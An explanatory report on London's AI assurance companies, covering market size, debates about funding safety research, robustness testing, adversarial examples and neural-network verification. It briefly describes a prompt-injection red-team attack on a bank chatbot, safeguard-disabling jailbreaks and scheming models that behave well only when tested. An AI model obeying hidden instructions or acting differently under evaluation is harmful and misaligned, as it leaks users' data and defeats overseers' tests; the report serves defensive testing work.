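# Commercial AI assurance, interpretability and red-teaming companies in London

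## What these companies sell and how large the British market is

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. Developers can do this for their own products, and organisations can do it for AI they bought elsewhere. Third-party assurance comes from a company that neither built nor deploys the system. The best known of London's for-profit companies in and around this trade are Advai, Mindgard, Leap Labs, Holistic AI and Prolific. Their customers are one possible source of money for research on the dangers of advanced AI, alongside governments, charities and AI developers. What each company sells determines whether its customers pay for such research or mainly for compliance and ordinary security work.

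### Five products

Advai tests robustness, which is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unusual or deliberately hostile. For example, to test software that detects vehicles in drone footage, a tester adds fog, glare and blur to the footage, then tries adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that a model gets them wrong. A patterned sheet on a truck's roof might be enough to hide it from the software. The customer learns which conditions cause the software to miss vehicles.

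Mindgard, a spin-out founded to sell technology developed at Lancaster University, offers red-teaming, which means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weaknesses before others do. For example, if a bank runs a chatbot that can look up account records, a red team might hide an instruction in an uploaded document telling the chatbot to reveal another customer's balance. If the attack works, the bank gets a record of it and advice on fixing the weakness. Red-teaming overlaps with robustness testing when the hostile input is an adversarial example, but it does not cover natural conditions such as fog.

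Leap Labs's business is interpretability, meaning methods for finding out what a trained model has learned and why it gives a particular output. For example, a model that reads chest X-rays may score well because it has learned to recognise a mark that one hospital's scanner prints in the corner of the image. Accuracy tests on that hospital's images would not reveal this, but a method that shows which parts of the image affect the model's answer could.

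A governance platform, such as Holistic AI's, is software that lists an organisation's AI systems, scores their risks and keeps records for auditors and regulators. An employer with forty AI tools could use it to flag the one that screens job applications as high-risk, store the results of that tool's bias tests and give the records to an auditor on request.

Prolific sells access to study participants. For example, a developer may want to know which of two versions of a chatbot misleads users more often. Prolific finds several hundred participants of the right ages and countries, handles their payment and passes their answers back. The developer designs the study and draws the conclusions, so Prolific provides an input to assurance more than assurance itself.

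Official descriptions divide the market in different ways. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), in which four British regulators work together, distinguishes governance, empirical and technical approaches. The government's market study has two groups, one for advice and procedures and one for technical tools. Neither scheme separates work on the most capable models from work on a bank's chatbot.

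### Telling safety research from testing and compliance

For that purpose a different classification is more useful, one that looks at each piece of work and leaves the company's label aside:

- Frontier safety research is new work, usable by others, on preventing severe harm from frontier models or loss of control over them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time.
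- Applied testing and security is finding and fixing faults in a customer's own AI system, mostly with known methods.
- A compliance service is work or software that helps a customer show it meets a law, standard or internal policy.

Work counts as frontier safety research only if it is new, others can use it, and it concerns severe harms from frontier models. The attack on the bank's chatbot is applied testing and security if the trick is an old one, the report goes only to the bank, and the worst outcome is a leaked balance. If the red team instead finds a new trick that works on every leading model and publishes it with a defence, the classification depends on the harm. The work is good security research on an ordinary harm if the trick only exposes account data, and frontier safety research if it also switches off a frontier model's safeguards against helping to build a biological weapon.

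A published advance in recognising trucks through fog counts as applied testing, however good the science, so novelty and openness are not sufficient. The governance platform is a compliance service because its main output is evidence for an auditor. Prolific's participants are classified by the study they take part in, which may be an alignment experiment or a test of a shopping assistant.

Under this test, original work that a company does for a frontier developer under a confidentiality agreement counts as applied testing, even if it helps the developer make its model safer, because nobody else can build on it. Some of this work is mentioned in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. If it isn't mentioned there, outsiders can't credit the company, and a count of public research will understate its contribution.

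### The official count

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the latest official measurement of the British market in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024). DSIT led on AI policy until the Prime Minister broke it up in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models.

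The study drew on several pieces of commissioned research. The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated the size of the market and found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in the UK. DSIT published that assessment as an annex. DG Cities studied awareness and attitudes by surveying 1,347 business leaders in seven industries and interviewing 30 senior ones. Of those surveyed, 98% were familiar with risk assessments and only 35% with red-teaming. Thinks ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

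| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, with assurance as part of their core offering | 84 | 16% |
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The count excludes charities, universities and research institutes because they do not provide commercial services. The study does not name any of the five London companies.

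The 524 firms together generate an estimated £1.01 billion of gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what a firm produces minus the value of the goods and services used to produce it. A testing company that bills £1 million and spends £300,000 on cloud computing and outside contractors adds £700,000, most of which goes to wages and profit. Revenue is therefore larger than GVA. *Where are we now with AI assurance* (2025), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, mistakenly gives the £1.01 billion as revenue.

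Specialists make up 16% of the firms but produce 36% of the total value, or £0.36 billion. They average about £4.3 million each, compared with £1.5 million for the rest. DSIT describes most of the specialists as very small, small or medium-sized businesses, which suggests that a few larger ones raise the average.

The AI assurance industry employs an estimated 12,572 people, 96% of them at specialists or AI developers. That leaves about 500 people across the other 215 firms, an average of two to three per firm. The total of 524 firms therefore includes many for which assurance is a sideline.

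The recorded number of specialists has grown fast, from 17 in a 2023 government study to 84 in Frontier Economics' count. Some of that growth may reflect a more thorough search, since the earlier study covered the whole AI sector, whereas Frontier Economics looked specifically for assurance suppliers.

AI developers are the largest group. DSIT says this is because they can see how a model was made, while an outside company often cannot. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that even AISI, the state's own tester, has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. A London start-up has less to bargain with than AISI does. Limited access matters more for frontier safety research than for compliance, since a governance platform can do much of its job with a customer's documents.

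Two UK government reports give a sense of scale. The *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* covers the whole British AI sector, and the *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* covers an older industry that also sells protection against technical failure and attack.

| | AI assurance (2024 study) | AI sector (2024) | Cyber security (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 524 | over 5,800 | 2,603 |
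| GVA | £1.01 billion | £11.8 billion | £9.1 billion |
| Staff | 12,572 | 86,139 | 69,600 |
| GVA per worker | about £80,000 | about £137,000 | about £131,000 |

An AI developer that sells assurance can appear in more than one column, and the studies used different methods, but assurance is still much smaller than either neighbouring sector. DSIT's claim that the British market is larger than those of the United States, Germany and France is true only relative to the size of each economy.

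These figures don't show how much of the £1.01 billion pays for frontier safety research. DSIT sorted suppliers by type of firm, and its total combines spending on frontier model testing with spending on hiring audits.

### Why 161 firms, and why £18.8 billion

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a policy paper from September 2025, repeats the figures of 524 firms and £1.01 billion but also gives a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms. It attributes the 161 to the same November 2024 analysis, so they must be a subset of the 524.

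It is less clear which subset the 161 covers, because the government did not publish how it reached the figure. The roadmap is about third-party providers, which it describes as a relatively small part of the market. This suggests that the count excludes AI developers and in-house adopters. The 161 may well be the 84 specialists plus 77 of the diversified firms, perhaps those with headquarters in Britain. But the 77 is just 161 minus 84, and a different mix of firms could give the same total.

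The figure for 2035, by contrast, rose from £6.53 billion of GVA, as forecast in 2024, to "over £18.8 billion" in the roadmap. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* bases the lower figure on the assumption that the market will keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of its present barriers persist. The higher figure depends on Britain addressing the barriers to widespread AI adoption. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product, meaning that people buy more of it when they use more AI. The roadmap thus describes a more favourable future from the same starting point, and reports no new growth.

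The market would have to grow by about 18.5% a year from £1.01 billion in 2024 to reach £6.53 billion, and by about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion. The higher total is more than one and a half times the value added by the entire British AI sector in 2024.

Other numbers in the 2024 study need similar care. It puts the gap between suppliers' current turnover and what customers might spend at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a wide range for a market of this size. It also cites, as a sign of growth, a prediction that the UK's AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035, though the same passage puts the whole world's AI industry at perhaps $184 billion in 2024.

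Frontier Economics also identified barriers that more AI adoption would not remove by itself. One is positive externalities, or benefits to people who did not pay. A company that pays for testing protects the public as well as its own customers, so it tends to buy less testing than would be best for everyone. This barrier should affect frontier safety research most, since others can by definition use it. The market could therefore reach either forecast with very little of the growth going to such research.

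No newer official count of assurance firms appears to exist. The annual *Artificial Intelligence sector study*, now the responsibility of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, runs to 2025 but measures AI companies as a whole. The UK government's *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security* is closest to Mindgard's line of work. It found that companies selling security for AI are typically small or micro, with a median of 16 UK staff, though they compete with more than 50 larger multinationals.

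These companies are hard to count because the standard industry codes fit them badly. The UK government's *Digital and Technologies economic statistics technical report* (2026) explains that officials now build their technology statistics company by company for that reason. The Office for National Statistics is also working on an account of AI in the economy, and its *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out the approach. The government's most visible recent step on assurance was to launch a stakeholder consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the chartered institute for IT, as Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported.

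### How much of the market is in London

DSIT places between 47% and 69% of suppliers in London, or roughly 250 to 360 of the 524 firms. The South East has 5 to 12%, Scotland 5 to 11% and the North West 2 to 12%. *Code, capital, and clusters* (2026), a study published by Cambridge's Bennett School, finds 41.3% of British AI entities in London. Assurance suppliers look more concentrated there than AI entities in general, although the difference is small at the bottom of DSIT's range and the two studies counted different things.

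A company's address is also only a rough guide to where its work happens. Mindgard began in Lancaster and has offices in London and Boston. Sources differ on where Holistic AI is based, and some put its headquarters in the United States. For companies like these, "London" means a substantial presence in the city, though the founders may have done their original research elsewhere and may have customers on another continent.

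## Three views of what the market pays for

People disagree about whether the assurance market pays for frontier safety research. Some founders and investors argue that sales can fund it (the funding view). Safety researchers and civil society groups reply that customers want compliance and security, and that companies drift towards what their customers want (the drift view). Advai's public statements and much of British government policy fit a third view, that making deployed systems reliable is itself safety work, so the contrast between commercial work and safety research is misplaced (the reliability view).

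### Sales can fund safety research

Leap Labs gave an early version of the funding view in its 2023 founding announcement. The company, which has since changed its business, was building an "interpretability engine", software that would take in a trained model, ideally with its training data, and return a readable explanation of what the model had learned. The founders chose a for-profit company because they wanted to grow quickly and hire. They thought meaningful jobs for researchers were nearly as important as the researchers themselves to progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend.

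They also expected governments and companies to begin auditing powerful models, at least for bias, and wanted those audits to use their methods. Eventually they hoped to make a safety-focused interpretability system part of every leading AI lab's development process. Bias audits could then help pay for a method that frontier developers would later use on more serious problems. When a reader asked how the company would make money, the answer was that it would probably sell access to the engine, with free or subsidised access for some researchers. Another reader liked the plan, arguing that interpretability will only help with very advanced AI if people have already stress-tested it in real products.

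Other founders and investors put more weight on capital. Eric Ho left RippleMatch, a recruiting company he had co-founded, because he was worried about catastrophic risk from AI. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, he argues that the growth of a venture-backed company isn't limited by how much donors are willing to give. In BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*, Mawby and Landes cite an estimate of about $190 billion of venture capital in AI in 2025, and a single start-up that raised $180 million in its latest funding round, about as much as some of the biggest donors to AI safety give in a year. Donors are also few, so a charity depends on the opinions of a handful of people, while a company that loses one investor can try another.

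Companies can also offer early staff equity, which charities cannot. *There should be more alignment-driven startups* adds that if a company succeeds, its staff will have the skills and money to fund other safety projects.

Mawby and Landes think paying customers improve the work. They call revenue "a reality check" because researchers who only have to persuade grantmakers can spend years on something nobody uses. They also want companies working throughout the economy. The shop's terminal, the payment processor, the card network and the bank can all stop card fraud, and a business that deploys AI can similarly catch faults that the developer missed.

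None of this funds frontier safety research unless the work customers buy is also relevant to frontier models. A writer at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behaviour, discusses this problem in *The case for AGI safety products*. The writer defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can competently run safety research projects that would take an expert six months or longer.

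The writer answers that knowledge transfers in two ways. It transfers over time if AGI grows out of today's language models, because tools for testing and monitoring those models should still work, at least in part. It also transfers between problems. Few customers worry about scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers, but many worry about leaks of company data. A system for spotting leaks could be adapted to spot scheming, and access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrict a misaligned model. Common problems produce many more incidents to learn from, so the company can improve its methods faster than if it waited for cases of scheming.

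This is a stronger claim than saying a product's profits can fund separate research. If the product and the research share a method, nobody has to defend the research budget against the sales team. The writer accepts that the argument fails without transfer, and that people who think progress in safety depends on theoretical breakthroughs should reject it. The writer thinks theory and most governance research belong in non-profits.

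Ralston's Safe AI Fund invests in safety start-ups. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston argues that safety "will not scale through philanthropy or regulation alone", and that cybersecurity, now a $300 billion industry, shows how protection can make a technology easier to sell. But Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to deal with existential threats from misaligned systems, and wants public investment in that work. This exception covers a large part of frontier safety research.

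Ho guesses that companies will spend a mid to high single-digit percentage of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. That spending would support big businesses, but it would fund frontier safety research only if those businesses chose to do some.

### Customers pull companies towards compliance and security

In a comment under Ho's post, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described how a company might choose otherwise. In his example, a company sets out to test the most advanced models because they are the most likely to be dangerous. Only a few developers make such models, while many businesses use weaker ones and will pay well for tests of their own applications. The company takes that work. By the time it has hired people who like shipping products and brought in investors attracted by the product, it is hard to return to its original aim.

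Hobbhahn thought a company that sold a product only to subsidise research would face the same pressure, because it would need its best people on the product to survive. Nobody has to act in bad faith, since each step can be defended as a way to grow now and do more for safety later, and sometimes that is true.

Apollo has since moved into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, but the Apollo writer who argues for safety products still calls "getting pulled sideways" one of the main risks. A frontier developer that buys safety tests may also want tests of what its models can do, or environments to train them in, and may pay more for those. If the few frontier developers are too small a market, the company may end up serving ordinary businesses with products that have no clear use at the frontier.

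*Should you start a for-profit AI safety org*, by a career adviser in the field, traces the problem to what buyers want. Charities distort their work to please donors, but donors to AI safety usually want to make the world safer, while customers usually want their own lives made easier. More money then takes the company in the wrong direction faster. The adviser recommends trying a non-profit first, and considering a company if the handful of funders say no.

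One reader replied to Hobbhahn that donors cannot pay for all the alignment research worth doing, so the alternative to a compromised company may be no research at all. Mawby and Landes argue that drift can be healthy when the original plan was bad, and that non-profits also have bad incentives, such as chasing prestigious publications. Another reader told them that safety companies "almost inevitably" end up making things worse. The response was that Anthropic, which began as a safety company, does now accelerate frontier AI development, but that there are too few examples to call this a pattern. Neither side gave figures for how often companies drift.

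A separate criticism of auditing is that the compliance work may do little good. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses "audit-washing" to describe a company taking credit for an audit too weak to show whether the company meets laws and norms. One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against Google's services several times in the period it covered.

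A good audit can also fail if nobody enforces its findings. Facebook commissioned outside auditors to examine its civil rights record, and in 2020 they published an 89-page report that severely criticised the company. Facebook was not obliged to act on the report and said it would not make every change the auditors called for. Neither case is an audit of an AI model, but the incentives are similar.

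Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that internal AI audits easily become safety-washing, a show of safety with little behind it. They consider external audits better, but say these need credible standards, which industry cannot supply by itself. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, from ICLR Blogposts, is harsher and treats current bias audits as a way to make harmful systems look legitimate. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, links the fast growth of the audit business to new AI policy. If that is right, companies will tend to sell whatever the rules accept as an audit.

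Drift and audit-washing can occur separately. A company could stop testing frontier models and still do honest, useful audits for banks, or it could keep testing frontier models and give overly favourable reports to the developers who pay it.

### Making deployed systems reliable is safety work

David Sully, Advai's chief executive, recalls in the UK government's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* that everyone used to talk about the value AI would unlock and nobody asked what happens when it goes wrong. Advai responded by breaking AI systems to learn when and why they fail. Its leaders say this early work on robustness gave the company a head start when large language models arrived. If they are right, ordinary testing can prepare people for more capable systems even when that isn't its purpose.

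Advai had made the argument more directly in 2023, after OpenAI announced a project on controlling AI much smarter than people. Carruthers (2023), in *Superintelligence alignment and AI Safety*, replied on the company's website that alignment is a problem for everyone who uses any AI, and that the systems already in use need steering too. Carruthers distinguishes two kinds of failure:

- In an engineering failure, the algorithm does not do what its designers built it to do.
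- In a normative failure, it works as designed and the result is still unacceptable.

Carruthers's example of a normative failure is Apple's credit rating system, which found a pattern in its training data and favoured men. A chatbot that gives a child clear instructions for building a bomb would be another. On this account, OpenAI's project aimed to catch normative failures automatically, and Advai was already building automated tests for its customers' systems.

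The two problems may still need different tests. A biased credit model gives the same answers during an audit and afterwards, whereas a scheming model might behave well only when it detects a test. Methods that work on the credit model could therefore miss the behaviour that frontier researchers fear most.

Others outside the industry have come close to the same position. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) apply the safety engineering of critical systems, such as aircraft flight control, to AI safety frameworks, in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. They begin by asking what "the system" is. Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that safe, trustworthy AI and wide economic use are "actually the same thing", according to the record on openparliament.ca. Aguirre argued that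 people hold back from AI because they don't trust it. But the remedy Aguirre proposed, which no testing company can sell, was for developers to build AI for particular purposes instead of general replacements for people.

The reliability view also holds that the state can change what the market pays for. In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government presents assurance as a way to build confidence in AI and so increase its use. It also warns of new risks from highly capable AI and admits that market incentives to invest in new assurance methods are weak. It responded with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for tools that address those risks, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The whole fund equals about 1% of the market's value added in one year.

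Sully says that most leading AI research now happens behind closed doors in private companies, and that assurance firms need government support to keep up. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would use government procurement to provide steady demand for British testers. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes a milder measure from June 2026, in which the trade association is to bring together the companies that make assurance tools and the organisations that deploy AI at scale.

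Car safety is the favourite precedent. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) use the example of the seatbelt in *Going pro?*, a study of the assurance trade for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. A Volvo engineer designed the three-point seatbelt in 1959. Volvo gathered evidence from crash tests and waived its patent rights, other makers adopted the belt, and laws followed, so a company's ordinary product work became a public good. Mawby and Landes use the same story but say Volvo lost market share by waiving the rights, while Groves and colleagues say Volvo has kept gaining share through its reputation for safety.

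Groves and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engines look cleaner than they were. From this case, they conclude that assurance needs to be backed by enforcement.

A reader of Mawby and Landes made a more basic objection to reliability work. The reader argued that AI's mistakes slow its use, so fixing them speeds the spread of a dangerous technology and lets developers race harder at the same level of risk. The reply was that money and national security drive the race, and that it would happen with or without better safety methods. If the objection is right, a company could succeed completely at making deployed systems reliable and still make the world less safe.

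### Five points on which the views part

The three views lead to different expectations about the same companies.

| | Funding view | Drift view | Reliability view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the technical work new? | Yes, and it stays new as sales grow | At first, then known methods in a polished product | Partly, and known methods count if they work |
| What makes customers buy? | Failures they have suffered or fear | Laws, auditors and ordinary security needs | The wish to use AI with confidence, and government rules and contracts |
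| Who supplies the money, and for what? | Customers and investors, with a share going to research | Customers and investors, for the product; grants pay for any frontier research | Private customers, with government as a buyer and funder |
| Does the output help those who study frontier models? | Yes, they use the tools and build on the papers | Rarely, because the work is specific to each customer | Yes, because methods carry over from ordinary systems |
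| Does paid assurance find and report faults? | Yes, because missed faults cost customers money | It finds what the customer is happy to hear | Yes, if standards and enforcement support it |

**Is the technical work new?** When the research was done matters as much as its quality. Papers that founders wrote at a university before they had customers show what public grants paid for. New methods that appear after several years of sales are better evidence for the funding view. A move from papers to product features would suggest drift, unless the company has only stopped publishing its findings.

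Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, describes today's safety market as very small and expects people to pay once AI failures hurt them. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or study assurance, and most named regulation and market forces as the main drivers of a professional industry. One said that auditors were finding a lot of work in banking, healthcare and manufacturing, which are already closely regulated. Others mentioned legal liability. One interviewee from a multinational consulting firm said the firm had asked a company it already worked with to go through certification, which later helped the company work with the firm's peers. BCS's *What is AI assurance* also reports faster adoption where regulation already requires testing, and weak demand elsewhere because many buyers do not fully understand the service.

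Most of this evidence comes from people who sell or study assurance, and buyers might describe their motives differently. Motives also overlap, since a bank that tests its chatbot to avoid a fine may also fix a dangerous fault. Changes in the law make the motives easier to separate. If sales rise with a new rule and fall when a government delays it, buyers are probably paying for compliance.

An investor may pay for several years of research before a company has any customers, so investment shows that someone hopes for a market but not that one exists. Government money may be revenue or something closer to research funding. A defence ministry that buys a test of its own drone software is a customer, while one that pays for a new method and publishes it is more like a research funder. The funding view needs evidence that revenue, or investment made in expectation of revenue, pays for research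 that others can use.

**Does the output help those who study frontier models?** The answer tests the claim about transfer. Adoption by AISI or a frontier developer is stronger evidence than a citation, because a paper can mention frontier models without changing how anyone tests them. The reliability view also needs some transfer to address worries about frontier models, although its holders would value a safer hospital system even without it.

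**Does paid assurance find and report faults?** The tester's customer is often the company with most to lose from a bad result. Groves and colleagues call a tester hired by the company under review a "second party" and reserve "third party" for reviewers with no such tie. The British government uses "third party" less strictly. In its roadmap, the government acknowledges that the quality of assurance is unclear, and cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports that the institute found limited evidence on whether current assurance approaches work, and that many governance approaches still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure. Customers have little reason to publish a bad result,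 so a lack of damning reports could mean that the systems are sound, the tests are weak, or the reports stay private.

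## Advai and robustness testing for defence customers

Advai's early customers were parts of the British Ministry of Defence (MOD). A defence ministry is a likely buyer of new technical work because it has a research budget and enemies who will look for faults in its AI.

### From military vision systems to banks

David Sully co-founded Advai in 2020. That year the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a Ministry of Defence body that funds ideas from outside the ministry, began funding its projects. In the first project, according to the UK government, Advai developed ways to attack and defend computer vision and language-processing AI. It looked for changes that cause a model to make errors but that people would not notice.

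Advai then worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the MOD's research laboratory, on physical adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that disrupt image recognition. By April 2025 Advai had almost finished a second phase of that work. DASA and Dstl were paying Advai to develop methods, which is closer to funding research than to buying an assessment of a finished product.

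Public money seems to have affected what Advai was willing to try. After a DASA event, Carruthers (2024) wrote in *Participant at DASA Security Showcase* that visible public-sector interest gave the company the confidence to take on research that would otherwise be risky or impractical. This is the company's own view, offered to an audience that included its funders, but it fits the order of events, since the defence projects came before the commercial products.

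Advai then moved on to large language models, announcing in October 2023 that it would look for weaknesses in them with the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government team that later became AISI (Advai, 2023). Testing these models takes far more computing power than testing a vehicle detector, so in May 2024 Advai began working with EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. EPCC (2024) described Advai as a company that had grown out of MOD contracts and was now applying its technology to commercial AI.

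Advai's civil work includes taking part in AI Live Testing, a programme in which the Financial Conduct Authority works with financial firms that are trying out AI. Advai also offers to compare providers of identity-verification software and to assure language models. It divides its products by user. Advai describes Advance as an intensive review of how ready a customer is for AI, Versus as a workbench on which developers run attacks and monitor models, and Insight as a version for managers without technical training.

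Advai lists its testing and evaluation service on G-Cloud 14, a government catalogue of cloud services, at £30,000 per licence per month, or £360,000 a year. It offers no free trial or discount for educational organisations. The listing does not include sales figures. Advai also says in the listing that it knows of no market equivalents for stress-testing and red-teaming AI, although Mindgard appears to sell similar services.

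Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews with officials and suppliers for *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, a study by the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. They found that defence and security organisations want AI that gives them an operational advantage, fear errors that could kill people, have policies to follow and need to check what AI suppliers tell them. These organisations hire outside testers largely because they lack skilled staff, money and time. The intelligence agencies adopted AI earlier and built up their own expertise, so they do most of their assurance themselves and use outside tools only for specialised tasks.

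A buyer with these motives needs a competent tester. It needs a new method only when the known ones fail.

### How a robustness test works

Advai has described its methods in two case studies that the OECD published with the British government. *Advai: Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* covers object detection. *Advai: Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems* covers how to decide where a customer can safely use a system.

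The tester begins with natural faults, those a person could think of in advance, by adding fog, camera noise, bad lighting or rotation to images that the model handles well. These conditions are often missing from the training data because they are rare. Advai gives the example of a foggy day in California, which may hardly ever appear in training images taken there.

The tester gradually increases each fault and records when performance falls. Suppose a detector finds 96 of 100 vehicles in clear images, 93 in light fog, 88 in moderate fog and 61 in thick fog. A customer who needs to find at least 85 can use it up to moderate fog. That limit is an operating boundary, a condition beyond which the customer should expect the system to fail. A full set of boundaries would also cover darkness, distance, camera angle and combinations of conditions, because a detector that can handle fog and dusk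 separately may fail when they occur together.

Adversarial faults, which people would be unlikely to guess, come next. To look for them, the tester uses an algorithm that searches for a small change that does as much damage as possible. Advai says this is worth doing even when the customer has no enemies, because sensitivity to tiny changes suggests that a system is fragile in general, and the search often uncovers natural weaknesses as well.

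The customer can then repair the model, for example by adding artificial fog to some of the training images. Advai warns that a more robust model may lose some accuracy on ordinary images, and that repairs can increase computing costs. The tester has to repeat the tests after a repair and whenever the customer updates the model or brings in new data.

Monitoring continues the work once the system is in use. Nobody in the field counts the vehicles a detector misses, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as images much darker or blurrier than any in the tests. When conditions cross an operating boundary, the software can warn its operator or hand the decision to a person.

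Advai acknowledges that its tests do not cover every possible attack, that customers must decide how much failure is acceptable, and that very strict boundaries can make a system less useful. But neither case study names a customer or gives failure rates from before and after the work, so readers cannot tell how effective it was.

### Finding the worst small change

An adversarial example has a more exact definition than "an input altered to fool a model". It is the input plus the change, of at most a given size, that most increases the model's error. Let x be the input, y the correct answer, f the model and L a measure of its error. If the limit on the change to each input is e, the attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

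maximise L(f(x + d), y), with every part of d between −e and +e

For example, a small model could multiply three input numbers by the weights 2, −1 and 1, add the results, and output "vehicle" if the total is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1), the total is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the model outputs "vehicle".

To lower the score as much as the limit allows, the attacker moves each number against the sign of its weight. The first and third numbers go down by e and the second goes up by e. The score falls by 2e + e + e = 4e, so it reaches zero when 4e = 0.9, or e = 0.225.

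| Limit on each change (e) | Worst input | Lowest possible score | Can the decision flip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.0) | 0.5 | No |
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.4, −0.1) | 0.1 | No |
| 0.225 | (0.275, 0.425, −0.125) | 0 | At the threshold |
| 0.25 | (0.25, 0.45, −0.15) | −0.1 | Yes |

Random noise is much less effective. If each number moves up or down by 0.25 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations flips the decision. The other seven leave the score at 0.4 or more.

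The gap widens as the number of inputs grows. With a thousand inputs whose weights are all 1 or −1, the worst change moves the score by 1,000e, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 32e, because most of them cancel out. An image has many thousands of inputs, so a model can work well despite camera noise and still fail on a deliberate change too faint for a person to see.

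An attacker has no fixed weights to read off in a neural network, but can calculate how the error would respond to a slight change in each input, take a small step in the direction that increases the error most, and repeat. This usually finds a damaging change, though not always the worst one. If a tester fails to fool the model this way, the model may be robust, or the tester may have searched badly.

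### Proving that no change works

Formal verification removes this doubt by proving a statement about every permitted change at once. In the small model, the score is always at least 0.9 − 4e. With a limit of e = 0.2, the score cannot fall below 0.1, so no permitted change flips the decision. Testing a million altered inputs at that limit without finding a failure would not prove this.

Proofs about neural networks are harder because the networks are not linear. Many consist largely of units that pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero. If a unit's input could be either positive or negative within the permitted range, the verifier has to check both cases. Thirty such units give more than a billion combinations of cases.

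A faster approach is to compute only the highest and lowest value each unit can take, layer by layer. This is safe but can be too pessimistic. For example, if two units always carry the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a verifier that keeps only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −1 to 1. If the verifier's lower bound for the final score is above zero, the proof is complete. If not, the model may still be robust, and the verifier has to split the problem into smaller pieces and try again.

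Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the rules of an annual competition between these tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A tool earns ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the method of ranges with splitting. All seven tools in the final ranking came from universities and public research bodies, and the teams behind at least five of them share their code. Kaulen and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an open problem.

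Safe Intelligence sells AI verification software. Alessio Lomuscio, a professor of safe AI at Imperial College London, founded the company in 2021 as a spin-out from the university. Silverman, in *Safe Intelligence raises £4m to build safe and reliable AI*, explains how verification differs from ordinary testing with the example of an AI autopilot landing at sunset. A tester would check how the autopilot copes with the light of one sunset, while the company's software checks a set of lighting changes that a sunset could produce. The software's intended uses include lending decisions and autonomous cargo aircraft, so the company's first markets are mostly civil.

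A proof covers only changes that have been described mathematically, and limits on individual pixels describe some common changes badly. If a camera shifts slightly, a pixel at the edge of a white van may go from fully bright to fully dark. A limit large enough to allow that would allow every possible image, and no useful model gives the same answer for every image. This also weakens Advai's argument that adversarial tests reveal natural weaknesses. They may often do so, but a model that withstands every faint change to an image's pixels could still fail when the camera tilts.

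*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) presents GeoRobust, a method that searches over the few numbers that describe a rotation, shift or change of scale instead of altering individual pixels. It repeatedly divides the range of possible transformations to close in on the worst one.

The guarantee relies on an assumed limit on how fast the model's output can change, and the proof fails if that limit is wrong. Suppose a detector's score cannot change by more than 0.1 per degree of rotation, and a verifier checks every second degree and finds no score below 0.3. Every angle in between is within one degree of a checked one, so the score cannot fall below 0.2 at any angle.

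Safe Intelligence works on the same problem with a method called H²V. According to AI Engineer's *BDD, ADR, PRD, WTF*, a conference page for a talk by one of its staff, the company reported in 2025 that it had validated image classifiers with up to 300 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. That size is a large advance on small test networks, but the leading language models are many times bigger. The guarantee again holds only under certain conditions.

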